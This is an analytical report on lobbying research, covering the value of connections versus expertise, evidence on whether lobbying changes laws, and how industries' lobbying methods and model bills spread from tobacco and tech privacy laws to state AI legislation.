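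Lobbyists with Republican ties lost their advantage in fees after Democrats took control of Congress in January 2007, according to the yearly totals in Bertrand and colleagues' appendix. In 2006 they accounted for $521 million in fees, compared with $293 million for lobbyists with Democratic ties. By 2008 the lobbyists with Democratic ties were ahead, at $405 million to $369 million, although a Republican was still president. These figures cover only people whose biographies mention a party, about 2,300 lobbyists in 2008.

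Something similar seems to have happened after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. The Dispatch reported that firms close to the administration were growing quickly. One of them, Miller Strategies, earned almost twice as much in the first half of 2025 as in all of 2024. However, growth at a few well-known firms is weaker evidence than ten years of reports.

The economists applied similar reasoning to expertise. If knowledge of a subject were scarce, specialists could charge more when Congress took the subject up and demand for their help rose. The economists tracked total spending on each subject and found that specialists' pay did not rise with it. Instead, more lobbyists moved in, most of them non-specialists. A 10 percent increase in spending on a subject went with about 5 percent more people lobbying on it, while the share of specialists fell slightly.

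Specialists made up 14 percent of the lobbyists who worked on the federal budget. If spending doubled, the estimates imply that there would be about 141 lobbyists for every 100 before, and only about 4 of the 41 newcomers would be specialists. The mix would change only modestly, since 86 of the original 100 were already non-specialists. The definition of a specialist also exaggerates the change, because it requires lobbyists to earn a quarter of their fees from the same subject in every active year. Anyone who switches to a busy subject in mid-career therefore counts as a non-specialist there, however quickly they learn it.

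The pay result is therefore more informative than the head count. Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for it. Expertise may be easy to get, perhaps because clients can bring in experts from industry or universities, or it may not matter much for winning. Retainers could also help explain it, since a fee agreed in advance won't rise as soon as a subject gets busy.

The watchdog group Public Citizen counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, up 168 percent since 2022 (cited in Sludge 2026). If AI follows the earlier pattern, most of the newcomers worked on something else before, and the few who already knew the subject may not have been able to charge much more for that knowledge.

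### Why connections are scarcer

Bertrand and colleagues conclude that lobbying relies on both connections and expertise, and that connections are scarcer. They reject the view that lobbyists are simply experts who inform legislators. They also reject the view that lobbyists offer only access, because specialists keep more contacts in the other party.

The 2011 working paper of the same study was blunter, calling connections central to what lobbyists do and reporting a "considerably larger" premium for them. That version shaped much of the early commentary. Sunlight Foundation's *Is it better for lobbyists to be smart or well-connected?* said that lobbyists will abandon their areas of expertise to keep up personal ties. The evidence doesn't support that, because it was mostly non-specialists who followed politicians to new subjects, and they had no single area of expertise to abandon.

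In the published article, the economists doubt that lobbyists could charge such fees if they only passed on other people's research. They think a connected lobbyist adds credibility. They quote a 2006 speech in which Boehner said that many of the lobbyists who visit House offices are "for all practical purposes, complete mysteries to us". Without a long relationship, he said, members have no way to tell an honest lobbyist from a dishonest one. On this account, connections are valuable because legislators then know whose information to trust.

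### What a generalist may know

The Herfindahl index measures how widely a lobbyist's fees are spread, which is only a rough guide to what the lobbyist knows. An expert in tax law who advises a bank, a drug company and a farm cooperative might look like a generalist because the reports also list banking, pharmacy and agriculture. A new lobbyist with one client looks like a specialist, even with no background in the client's business.

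Generalists may also be good at judging what Congress is likely to accept, which the form has no heading for. Liu studied requests for federal food and agriculture spending, and classed former officials as generalists if their government jobs had not tied them to a particular policy area. These generalists asked for smaller changes than other lobbyists did, and the final amounts came closer to what they had requested. Knowing what Congress is likely to accept is useful, but a lobbyist who asks for less will also find it easier to look successful.

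The client may supply the technical knowledge. In November 2010, the economists looked up the staff that two large lobbying firms listed under technical subjects. At Patton Boggs, only 2 of the 19 people listed under clean technology had technical training, and neither was a registered lobbyist. All three listed under biotechnology had such training, but none was registered. At Cassidy & Associates, half of the ten people listed under aerospace had relevant training, which the economists took to include military service. Firms evidently don't always need technical staff to sell access, even on technical subjects.

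A company that builds AI already employs researchers who can explain to a senator's staff how a model was trained, and it can hire an outside firm to arrange the meeting. The firm's lobbyist may be a well-connected generalist who knows little about AI but brings a researcher who knows a lot. Data on lobbyists' fees and subjects would include the lobbyist but not the researcher, unless the researcher had also registered. So if lobbyists earn little extra for expertise, that doesn't mean legislators make decisions without it.

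### Later evidence on both sides

McCrain, who counted former office colleagues instead of donations, also found that better-connected lobbyists earn more. LaPira and Thomas (2014), in *Revolving door lobbyists and interest representation*, looked at clients instead of fees. They reasoned that former officials hired only for their subject knowledge would serve no wider a range of clients than other lobbyists. In a sample of about 1,600 lobbyists, former congressional staff who had worked their way up served clients from a wider range of industries, while former members of Congress did not. LaPira and Thomas infer that senior staff sell access. This inference is weaker than the finding, because a former staff director also knows how a bill moves through committee, which is useful to almost any industry.

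Knowledge of procedure is the main reason it is hard to separate the value of a lobbyist's contacts from the value of their expertise. Ban, Palmer and Schneer (2019), in *From the Halls of Congress to K Street*, estimated how much each lobbyist adds to a contract and found that former staff earn more than their peers in uncertain times. Liu found that companies in four large industries relied more on former government employees when they saw more political risk ahead. Uncertain clients may want someone who can tell them which bills are likely to move and who will decide, which takes both contacts and experience. Ban and colleagues also compared people who had narrowly won a seat in Congress with people who had narrowly lost, and found that the winners later brought in more lobbying revenue. The two groups were probably much alike beforehand, so the most likely reason is the winners' time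 in Congress, which would have given them both contacts and knowledge.

None of these studies tests whether the client got a better law. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (2019), a survey by Bombardini and Trebbi, who had studied donations and committee moves, lists the effect of lobbying on policy among the main things researchers still don't know how to measure properly.

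## Whether access changes laws, and what that predicts for AI

Clients pay extra for connected lobbyists, but a lobbyist can earn that premium without changing any law. Access matters only if it changes what a politician does, and researchers disagree about what it changes. A legislator might return a favour, learn something new, get more work done, or trust a request that would otherwise go unread.

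### From a meeting to a clause

In the crudest account, lobbyists arrange trades in which a client donates to a legislator, who then votes the client's way. Neither side can sue the other for breaking such a deal, so something else has to make them keep it. Hall and Deardorff describe two suggestions. The parties may expect to deal with each other for years, or the client may pay part of the money before the vote and the rest afterwards. The sums are also puzzlingly small. The median donation from a political action committee (PAC), through which a company or union gives to candidates, was well under $1,000.

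Bombardini and Trebbi consider American farm subsidies, which came to $22 billion in 2000. Agribusiness PACs gave less than $3.7 million in that election cycle, so the industry got about $6,000 for every dollar donated. A return that high should have led other industries to donate much more, but it didn't. Bombardini and Trebbi think the calculation leaves out votes. They estimate that winning one vote through campaign spending costs between $200 and $400, and about 4 million voters had ties to farming. If each of those votes is worth $400 to politicians, the industry offered $1.6 billion in support, and the return drops to about $14 per dollar. An industry with few employees in most districts would have fewer votes to offer and would have to give more money instead.

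Lobbyists might also persuade legislators by telling them things they don't know. They may exaggerate, but in some economic models the expense of lobbying makes their claims more credible, because a client wouldn't pay for a big campaign if little were at stake. Hall and Deardorff object that lobbyists trying to persuade should target undecided legislators, whom they seldom approach. Legislators also get plenty of advice from colleagues, party whips and constituents, and don't need a long technical report to choose between yes and no.

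The report makes more sense as free labour for an overstretched ally who plans to write or defend a bill, which is how Hall and Deardorff see most lobbying. An aide with three hours a week for AI can do much more if a lobbyist has already drafted the section and counted the votes. The legislator's opinion stays the same, so a study of voting records would miss the effect. Hall and Miler (2008) extend the argument to oversight of government agencies, where lobbyists make it easier for legislators to challenge decisions they already dislike.

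Evidence from the states gives this some support. Hertel-Fernandez studied model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates business-drafted legislation among state legislators. The bills were more likely to become law where legislators spent less of their time on legislation and had fewer resources, and in states with conservative lawmakers. Free drafting seems to work best where legislators lack help and already agree with the drafter.

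Hirsch, Kang and colleagues, in *Lobbyists as Gatekeepers*, also start from the shortage of time, but they think lobbyists save it by screening requests. Suppose a client wants a lower tariff on a material it imports. The politician doesn't know how many manufacturers in the district care about the price. Her staff could find out, which takes time, or she could rely on a lobbyist who already knows. But once she trusts the lobbyist, clients with bad requests will pay for an introduction too, and a lobbyist who cares only about money will be tempted to take them on. She can foresee this, so she won't trust that lobbyist. A lobbyist who shares her views, or who cares about her as a friend, has a reason to turn bad requests away. In the model, this lobbyist can therefore earn more than one who cares only about money.

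Hirsch and colleagues tested the idea on 219 lobbyists, using the same kind of foreign-client reports as Liu. Lobbyists were more likely to be in touch with politicians who shared their politics, and clients paid more for those contacts. But among lobbyists and politicians who were in touch, the politically closer pairs involved fewer clients. If lobbyists sold introductions to their friends as often as they could, those pairs should have involved more. There are other possible explanations for this pattern. For example, a lobbyist may visit the other party mainly to see committee chairs, whom every client needs, and spread the remaining clients over many friendly offices.

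In this model, a good request is one that suits the politician, though it may be bad for the public, as Bombardini and Trebbi point out. A lobbyist who can't judge a claim about the safety of an AI model may still know which requests would embarrass a particular senator at home. A well-connected generalist could screen requests or trade favours, while persuasion on a technical question calls for a specialist. Either could provide free labour, because some of the work is technical and some is counting votes.

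### Why lobbied bills pass more often

Testing whether access changes laws requires separating the effect of lobbying from the reasons people lobby. Even if lobbying did nothing, lobbied bills could pass more often than others. Suppose 100 bills each have a 20 percent chance of passing and another 100 each have a 2 percent chance. If clients hire lobbyists only for the first 100, because they don't want to waste money on hopeless bills, the lobbied bills will pass about ten times as often as the others.

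Data on energy policy show how misleading such comparisons can be. Kang (2015), *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, followed 538 proposals in the Congress of 2007–08. Kang tracked provisions instead of whole bills because Congress often moves a provision from one bill to another. For example, an energy bill from that Congress died, but its solar tax credit reappeared in the bank bailout law, so anyone who followed only the energy bill would have recorded a defeat for the solar industry. Kang grouped the main companies and trade associations into four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) and worked out which provisions each had lobbied for or against.

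| Who lobbied | Provisions | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 78 | 0% |
| Supporters only | 225 | 8.4% |
| Opponents only | 68 | 4.4% |
| Both sides | 167 | 13.8% |

In the table, provisions with lobbyists on both sides did better than those with supporters alone. This is more likely because opponents only bother to fight provisions that might pass than because opposition helps a provision.

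Researchers can get around the problem by choosing at random who gets lobbied, modeling how clients decide to lobby, or finding an outside circumstance that makes some clients lobby more than others. Bombardini and Trebbi describe a study of the last kind by de Figueiredo and Silverman, on earmarks for universities. Universities keep part of each federal grant to cover overheads, and those that keep a larger share gain more from a grant and lobby more. An extra dollar of lobbying brought in about one dollar of earmarks for most universities, but between $4.52 and $5.24 for those whose senator or representative sat on an Appropriations Committee.

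That is fairly good evidence that access can change what the government does. But the universities had access because of their location rather than whom they hired. Earmarks are also an easy case, because a few committee members can grant one and hardly anyone has a reason to object, while a rule for the whole AI industry has opponents from the start.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

The broadest test covered the issues lobbyists were working on, whether or not they made the news. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue he or she had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to what Medicaid pays for social workers in nursing homes. They counted 214 sides and 2,221 major participants,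 interviewed more than 300 people between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years.

According to its publisher's summary, *Lobbying and Policy Change* found that about 60 percent of the campaigns it studied failed to change policy, and that resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. One of the best predictors of success was whether a side was defending the policy already in place. A bill has to get through every committee, both chambers and the president, so its opponents can stop it at any one of those stages.

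Money predicted so little partly because rich and poor groups were often on the same side. Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007) found in *Does Money Buy Power?* that businesses had far more money than citizen groups, but the two sides of a given issue were fairly evenly matched. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues still give this as the main explanation in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*.

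One of the issues was a 3 percent tax on telephone bills, which Congress had introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups, from phone companies to consumer organisations, wanted to abolish it. They had money, a former White House counsel as their lobbyist, and no organised opposition. The House voted for abolition in May 2000 with only two members against, but the Senate had other priorities and the session ended before it acted. Supporters then got the measure into a spending bill, which the president vetoed for unrelated reasons. By the next Congress the budget surplus had gone, which ended the chance of a tax cut. The lobbyists had excellent access but lost because of timing. Banks also repeatedly failed to limit the growth of credit unions, which had a friendly regulator and a small-town image that no one wanted to attack.

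About 40 percent of the participants were government officials, who worked alongside outside groups and lobbied their own colleagues. The researchers found very few neutral decision-makers. This fits Hall and Deardorff's picture of lobbyists helping allies better than it fits the picture of lobbyists buying neutral decision-makers.

The study has a gap on generalists, because its results cover the resources of whole organisations and sides and don't isolate what one well-connected contract lobbyist adds. The researchers also feared that contract lobbyists wouldn't discuss clients' business, so they interviewed in-house lobbyists to choose the issues.

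Wealthy interests may also have won their most important battles before 1999 and then needed only to defend the results. A Cato Institute review of the book stresses that money still buys the chance to compete, and that issues affecting the poor hardly appear on Congress's agenda. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tries to reconcile the book with research by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of the most powerful interest groups help predict which policies the government adopts. A few entrenched groups could regularly get their way even if total spending on each side of an issue makes no difference.

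### Small effects on large sums

Kang's own estimate of what lobbying achieves comes from a model in which supporters and opponents compete by spending:

P = (π + S) / (1 + S + O)

Here P is a provision's chance of becoming law, and π is the chance it would have had without any lobbying. S and O measure the effect of the supporters' and the opponents' spending, and both are zero when there is no lobbying. Kang raises each coalition's spending to a power, which she estimates at 0.29, so doubling a coalition's budget increases its contribution to S or O by only about 22 percent.

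Kang found that lobbying changed the average provision's chance of passing by 0.054 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.021 to 0.415. A coalition that spent $3 million supporting a provision could raise its chance by at most 0.05 points. Spending the same amount against a provision that was certain to pass could lower its chance by up to 1.19 points, though the range of uncertainty includes no effect. For a provision with the average 8 percent chance, the formula gives a drop of about a tenth of a point. Where both sides lobbied, about a fifth of their effects cancelled out.

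Yet the coalitions earned average returns of 137 to 152 percent on their lobbying, because the provisions were worth so much to them. The coal coalition spent about $292,000 on each provision it lobbied on, and Kang estimates that the average provision was worth $802 million to it. Raising the chance of success by 0.04 percentage points would cover the cost.

Bombardini and Trebbi suspect that something is wrong with the model, because the effect of spending looks implausibly small and the value of a provision implausibly large. Kang offers a partial check on the values, using 27 provisions that authorised a specific amount of federal spending, mostly on renewable energy. They authorised $736 million on average, while she estimates the average value of a provision that directly affects renewables at $770 million. Money authorised is not the same as profit, but the two figures are at least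 of the same order of magnitude.

Kang notes that her result covers only provisions that someone had already introduced. Lobbyists may have more influence by keeping an idea out of every bill, which she could not observe. Bombardini and Trebbi also cite an estimate by Huneeus and Kim that a 10 percent increase in a company's lobbying raises its revenue by 3 percent. This suggests a larger benefit, although the estimate doesn't identify the policies that produced it.

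An average over hundreds of obscure provisions may also be a poor guide to a fight over a major bill. In 2009 and 2010 Congress considered the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. A study summarised on the economist Ashwin Rode's page at EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, used prediction markets to estimate how much each company stood to gain or lose, and compared that with its lobbying spending. It estimated that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing by up to 12 percentage points. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that the chance fell from 55 to 42 percent, and that companies expecting to lose lobbied more effectively than those expecting to gain.

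Both studies rely on models, so neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both find that lobbying works better against a proposal than for it. Their estimates of how much lobbying matters differ by a factor of more than 200, and some of that gap must come from differences between the cases. Lobbyists have far more opportunity to change the outcome when a single bill has an even chance of passing and would impose large costs on particular companies than when a provision is certain to fail. Federal preemption of state AI laws looks more like the climate bill than like Kang's average provision.

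### State bills and the people who schedule them

Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin require interest groups to report which bills they lobby on and which side they take. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, used these reports to examine whether lobbying wins committee members' votes and whether it influences which bills come up at all. They found no sign that lobbying won committee votes, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. Lobbying against a bill also predicted its fate better than lobbying for it did.

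A few leaders decide scheduling, often without explaining why, so a good contact should be useful here. Selection is still a problem, though, since a group that hears that a chair dislikes a bill might register its opposition because the bill is already in trouble.

Lobbyists can also try to change a bill they oppose instead of killing it. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* describes "constructive lobbying", in which a lobbyist who dislikes a bill offers information or money to help pass a modified version. Legislators who would distrust an outright opponent may listen to someone willing to work on the text. If the modified bill passes, a count of bills passed and failed would record a loss for the lobbyist's client, even if the client got nearly everything it wanted.

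Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, avoided the selection problem by choosing at random which legislators a lobbyist would brief on which bills. They ran four experiments in two state legislatures. In the only one with face-to-face meetings, a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature briefed members on bills to help veterans. Members co-sponsored 13.5 percent of the bills he briefed them on, while members nobody briefed co-sponsored 16.3 percent. When someone on the legislature's own staff delivered the same information, members co-sponsored 26.7 percent.

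Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are wary of information from lobbyists. The comparison with the staffer is weaker than it looks, because the staffer happened to be given two bills that were already popular. After adjusting for this, the staffer's advantage over no briefing was 4 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily be due to chance. An earlier experiment with the same staffer found an effect of about 5 points, which makes a real effect more plausible.

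In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed research to about 200 legislators and asked them to tweet in support of college funding. Hardly any did, whether or not they had received the research. These results are a reason for caution against assuming that a well-written briefing changes minds. They are much weaker evidence about access, because none of the lobbyists was a contract lobbyist and the text of the bills was largely settled before they started. One experiment excluded party leaders because the lobbyist had to be sure of reaching them, which suggests he thought they made the decisions.

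Camp and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Grose and others that points the other way. Lobbying a legislator's staff raised the legislator's public support for a budget item by 12 points when the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner, but not when the lobbyist made the case in the capitol building.

### What a one-point change is worth

High lobbying fees are compatible with small effects. Suppose a clause in a bill would be worth $50 million to a company, and a lobbyist can raise its chance of passing from 10 percent to 11. The extra percentage point is worth $500,000, so the company should be willing to pay up to that much, even though the clause will still fail about nine times out of ten. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists lost $182,000 a year when a senator they had worked for left office, which is the value of about a third of a point on one such clause.

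An effect of this size would be almost impossible to detect. A researcher would need nearly 15,000 bills of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of telling 10 percent from 11 by the usual statistical standard. Clients may therefore be spending their money sensibly even if studies find no effect, but the fees they pay don't prove that the effect exists.

If a rival would lose $50 million from the same clause and hires an equally good lobbyist, the chance goes back to 10 percent. Each company has spent up to half a million dollars without changing the odds, but neither can safely stop while the other continues. Some clients may have no particular clause in mind. Ban and colleagues describe an account by LaPira and Thomas in which companies buy lobbying as political insurance because they worry about what the government might do next.

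A lobbyist who changes a clause's chance of passing by one percentage point is worth hiring, but does not decide whether it passes. For connected generalists to decide how AI is regulated, their effects would have to be closer to those estimated for the climate bill, or they would have to make many small changes that all favour the same side.

### What to look for in the AI cases

If contacts matter most, we would expect AI companies to hire people close to whoever holds power, even people who have never worked on technology, and to hire different people when a new governor, committee chair or president arrives. Bills would change at points that few people watch, such as a late amendment, a negotiation with the governor after the legislature has voted, or a paragraph in a must-pass package. Opponents would respond by hiring well-connected lobbyists of their own.

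Hiring patterns alone would show only that clients believe contacts help. Changes made out of public view aren't conclusive either, because experts and allied staff also do much of their drafting privately. Better evidence would be a change that people without ties to the decision-maker had unsuccessfully requested, and that came soon after a company hired someone with such ties.

If expertise matters most, we would expect companies to hire specialists who work with both parties and to keep them when power changes hands. We would also expect legislators to adopt the specialists' technical language, such as a definition of a covered model or a threshold for computing power. Bombardini and Trebbi describe studies that matched companies' comments on proposed federal regulations against the final rules, and researchers could do the same with letters about an AI bill. A match would not show whether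 legislators used the text because it was good or because a friend sent it. The evidence for expertise would be stronger if a legislator who had opposed the company adopted its wording.

If neither matters much, outcomes should follow public opinion, party control and events. For example, Kang found that of the 493 energy provisions that failed in 2007–08, only two became law in the next four years. Both were meant to prevent oil spills, and Congress passed them after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. AI safety bills might likewise stall for years and then pass within months of a serious accident, whichever lobbyists the companies had hired. The most informative cases will be those where lobbyists push for one outcome and voters or party leaders want another.

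Under any of these views, a bill's failure is weak evidence that lobbying worked. Congress enacted only 4.1 percent of the bills and joint resolutions introduced in 2007–08, so a bill that a lobbyist takes credit for killing would usually have failed anyway.

The advantage of defending existing policy also helps industry in states with no AI safety law, but helps its opponents in Congress. In those states, companies that oppose a bill need to stop it only once. In Congress, the companies that want preemption have to get a law passed, while supporters of the state laws can win by blocking it. Industry should therefore find it easier to defeat or weaken a state bill than to win preemption, even if its lobbyists are equally well connected in both places. If Congress did override the state laws against public opposition, that would be much stronger evidence of influence than the defeat of a state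 bill.

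## How lobbying methods move from one industry to another

Lobbyists who move from privacy bills to AI bills bring their contacts, but they also know which amendments weakened the last bill, which trade associations will sign a letter, and which arguments worked on legislators with little time. Campaigners call these methods a playbook when one industry adopts them from another. A generalist with a good playbook could shape AI law without understanding AI or having many contacts in the legislature, because someone else has already worked out what to ask for.

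Industries can lobby in similar ways without learning from each other. Any company that sells the same product in 50 states will dislike having 50 sets of rules, whether or not another industry's lobbyists have influenced it. Critics of AI companies often assume that lobbying methods are passed from one industry to another. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), for example, argues that AI donors are copying the crypto industry's election spending and following the example of oil and drug companies.

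### How a method travels

The simplest way for a lobbying method to move between industries is for a lobbyist to change clients. Lobbying registrations can show that someone worked for both a social media company and an AI company, but that person may only have arranged meetings for each. Better evidence that a method moved would be the lobbyist using the same unusual tactic for both, or writing a memo that offered the new client what had worked for the old one.

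Firms and trade associations can pass on methods even when their staff change, because they keep old drafts and lists of local allies. A company that joins a coalition can use both. Membership lists and hearing records will show whether a coalition from one lobbying fight has reappeared in another. The case that methods moved between industries is stronger if the coalition was already using them before the new industry had its own lobbyists.

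Copied text is easier to trace than a copied idea. Two people who both want a weak law may each decide to exempt small companies, but they are very unlikely to write the same 30-word sentence by chance. A match still doesn't show who copied whom, or whether both copied a third document. To find out, researchers need the documents' dates, and ideally an early draft with the author's name on it.

Arguments are the hardest to trace. Companies in many industries warn of a "patchwork" of state laws, and most would have thought of that argument themselves. A shared briefing paper would be good evidence of copying, as would an argument that made sense for the old product but makes little sense for the new one.

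### What the tobacco papers show

The tobacco industry left an unusually full record because lawsuits forced the companies to release their internal papers. In January 1954, after research had linked smoking to lung cancer, the main cigarette makers took out newspaper advertisements promising to fund research into the link. They funded research for decades while disputing that anyone had proved it. The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo describing the method.

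When cities and counties restricted smoking, the industry lobbied for state laws that stopped them from going further than the state did, which is a form of preemption. Victor Crawford, a former Maryland state senator who became a lobbyist for the industry's trade association, explained why in a 1995 interview with the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. He said the companies could never win locally because the health advocates lived there and might be neighbours of the mayor, but the advocates couldn't compete with him in the state capital. On his account, the industry moved the decision to a place where its own lobbyists were better connected.

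More than 31 states had some form of tobacco preemption at the peak in the 1990s, and 23 still did in March 2018, according to *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption*. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* compared states with and without preemption at the end of 2001, when no state had a comprehensive statewide smoke-free law. States with preemption had fewer local smoking ordinances, and smoke-free workplace policies covered a smaller share of their indoor workers. The researchers adjusted for other differences between the states, but a state where the tobacco industry has many political allies might be slow to restrict smoking with or without preemption.

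Some of these methods passed to other industries through particular people. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how the physicist Frederick Seitz oversaw a medical research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds and later helped lead a think tank that disputed the evidence on global warming. Philip Morris's released papers show that the company gave the Washington lobbyist Richard Berman money to start the Guest Choice Network in 1995. The group defended smoking in restaurants and later, as the Center for Consumer Freedom, fought restrictions on food and soft drinks. Berman is close to a pure example of a generalist lobbyist, since he used the same method for different products.

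It is less clear whether preemption spread from tobacco to other subjects. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* notes that states have also overridden local rules on firearms and nutrition, and that preemption can be useful, for example to guarantee everyone a minimum level of protection. State governments could override cities long before there were cigarette lobbyists, so gun groups could easily have thought of it on their own.

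Public-health researchers have sorted companies' political tactics into categories. *Corporate Political Activity* (Ulucanlar, Lauber and colleagues, 2023) extended a catalogue of tobacco tactics to alcohol, gambling and highly processed food, and found much the same arguments and actions in each. The catalogue is useful for predicting what a company will do next, but a researcher who starts with tobacco's list will tend to notice the tactics that are on it. The comparison also can't show whether companies imitated each other or reached similar solutions because they had similar problems.

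### Counting copied bills

Text matching can cover far more cases than a historian reading memos. In one project, *USA Today* and the *Arizona Republic* compared nearly a million state bills, most of them introduced between 2010 and October 2018, with more than 2,100 model bills that their reporters had collected. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, the software first reduced words to their roots, so that "walked" and "walking" counted as the same word. If a bill and a model bill shared a keyword such as "guns", the software then looked for strings of at least six matching words. It scored each pair out of 100, based on the longest matching string and the number of shorter ones. The journalists counted only bills that scored 80 or more.

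At least 10,000 bills, about 1 percent of those examined, passed this test, and more than 2,100 of them became law, according to the National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills*. The journalists estimated that another 10,000 bills below the cutoff were probably copies too, so the total depends heavily on where they set it. The total also leaves out bills copied from models that their authors kept private, which are the kind a company is most likely to hand to a legislator.

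The Center for Public Integrity avoided that problem by comparing bills with each other. Its tool found at least 47,000 bills, out of nearly 1.2 million, that shared significant amounts of text with a bill in another state. This method finds bills copied from unpublished models, but it also finds bills that legislators borrowed from another state's law. The National Press Foundation's *How to Report on "Copycat Legislation"* points out that many states have nearly identical seat-belt laws, and that most opioid bills use a standard definition.

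LSE Blogs' *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* reports that political scientists have found state laws resemble one another more closely when a model bill exists on the subject, other things equal. But the legislators might have passed something similar anyway. Hertel-Fernandez found that ALEC's bills did best with conservative lawmakers who lacked time and staff, which suggests that a model bill mostly saves work for people who already like the idea.

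### Industry drafts of state privacy laws

California passed a consumer privacy law in 2018, and technology companies soon began proposing milder laws to other states. According to *Laboratories of Capture*, a report by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland (2026) for the reform group Issue One, a Microsoft policy director annotated the final draft of a Washington state privacy bill in 2019 and crossed out sections he didn't like. Microsoft's president called legislators, and the company's lobbying spending in the state rose from about $389,000 to over $1 million in a year, but the bill died in April.

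Virginia went better for the industry. *Tech industry groups are watering down attempts at privacy regulation* (Feathers and Ng, 2022) reports that state senator Dave Marsden, the chief sponsor of Virginia's 2021 law, said an Amazon lobbyist had written the first draft. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so consumers can't sue under it, and companies can mostly collect data unless consumers opt out. Marsden defended the lobbyist's role by saying that "there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything" and that privacy groups hadn't been paying attention. The privacy groups replied that they couldn't match the companies in every state at once.

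Lobbyists then took Virginia's law to other states. The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* found bills in 14 states that followed the same framework or a weaker one. The State Privacy and Security Coalition, which represents technology, retail and other companies, asked Hawaii's legislators to kill a bill because it wasn't close enough to Virginia's. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, found that lobbyists offered Connecticut's and Delaware's laws to Democratic states and Utah's and Virginia's to Republican ones. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator in Montana, discovered that lobbyists were pressing Utah's weak version on him while accepting Connecticut's stronger one in Maryland. He got a relatively strong bill passed, according to *The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025), an openly hostile account of the industry by the civil rights group Color of Change.

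Feathers and Ng counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms that represented five big technology companies and two of their associations in the 31 states that considered privacy bills. They traced 75 of these lobbyists to one California firm, Politicom Law, whose affiliates worked for Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 21 states. This is good evidence that the companies shared lobbyists and a plan.

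The evidence is mixed on whether those lobbyists offered contacts or draft text. In Utah, 13 of the five companies' 23 lobbyists had never registered in the state before, which is odd if the companies wanted old friends of Utah legislators. Some of the newcomers may have been former officials with many friends, but others were probably national staff who brought a draft and explained it. Utah's bill began when a lawyer for technology companies phoned his state senator and sent suggested wording. In Virginia, by contrast, Color of Change notes that Amazon had picked out Marsden years earlier in a programme to cultivate friendly politicians. Amazon therefore had both a contact and a draft, and we can't tell which mattered more.

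Legislators also relied on experts they considered neutral. Marsden and his colleagues took their questions to the Future of Privacy Forum, and Feathers and Ng found that more than three quarters of its funders were technology companies. The forum says that donors don't set its policy agenda.

### From privacy bills to AI bills

Several of the same people and groups now work on AI. Connecticut state senator James Maroney sponsored his state's privacy law and ran a working group that helped other states adopt similar ones. He then set up a group to do the same for AI, according to The Record's early 2024 article *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. The National Law Review describes a later version of the group as a coalition of lawmakers from 45 states with its own model bill.

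The State Privacy and Security Coalition has also taken up AI. When its lawyer William Chanes Martinez testified to New Mexico legislators in October 2025, it had more than 30 companies and six trade associations as members, including carmakers, health companies and payment card firms. He advised the legislators to pass a privacy law first, modelled on those of Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut, and to study AI before regulating it. He warned of a patchwork of laws, first on privacy and then on AI. His firm, Mariner Strategies, belongs to Andrew Kingman, who was the coalition's spokesperson in the privacy fights. Kingman has other clients, according to the Federalist Society's *Andrew Kingman*.

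These contract lobbyists serve many industries, but they aren't generalists as this report uses the word. Chanes Martinez holds professional certifications in privacy and AI governance, and privacy and AI law overlap. He pointed out that privacy laws already let people opt out of automated profiling when it leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A very similar phrase has appeared in an AI bill, and text-matching software might attribute it to lobbying. But the wording goes back to the European Union's privacy regulation, so any competent drafter could have found it there.

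The clearest case of company wording in AI bills comes from Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Workday circulated a confidential model bill on automated decisions. The Record obtained a copy and found closely matching language in bills in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. The key clause limited the rules to tools built, marketed or modified to be "the controlling factor" in a decision. An employer could therefore avoid the rules by saying that a human made the final choice, and the draft required no independent audit to check this. Workday replied that a system that decides alone should be treated differently from one that advises an informed person.

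Workday also said that it hadn't lobbied on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island, where its wording appeared anyway. If so, the text reached those states some other way, perhaps from legislator to legislator. A template can spread through a network of legislators without a lobbyist in every state capital. Maroney confirmed that Workday had sent him its draft and that he had considered its ideas, and a second Workday executive presented the company's vision to his working group.

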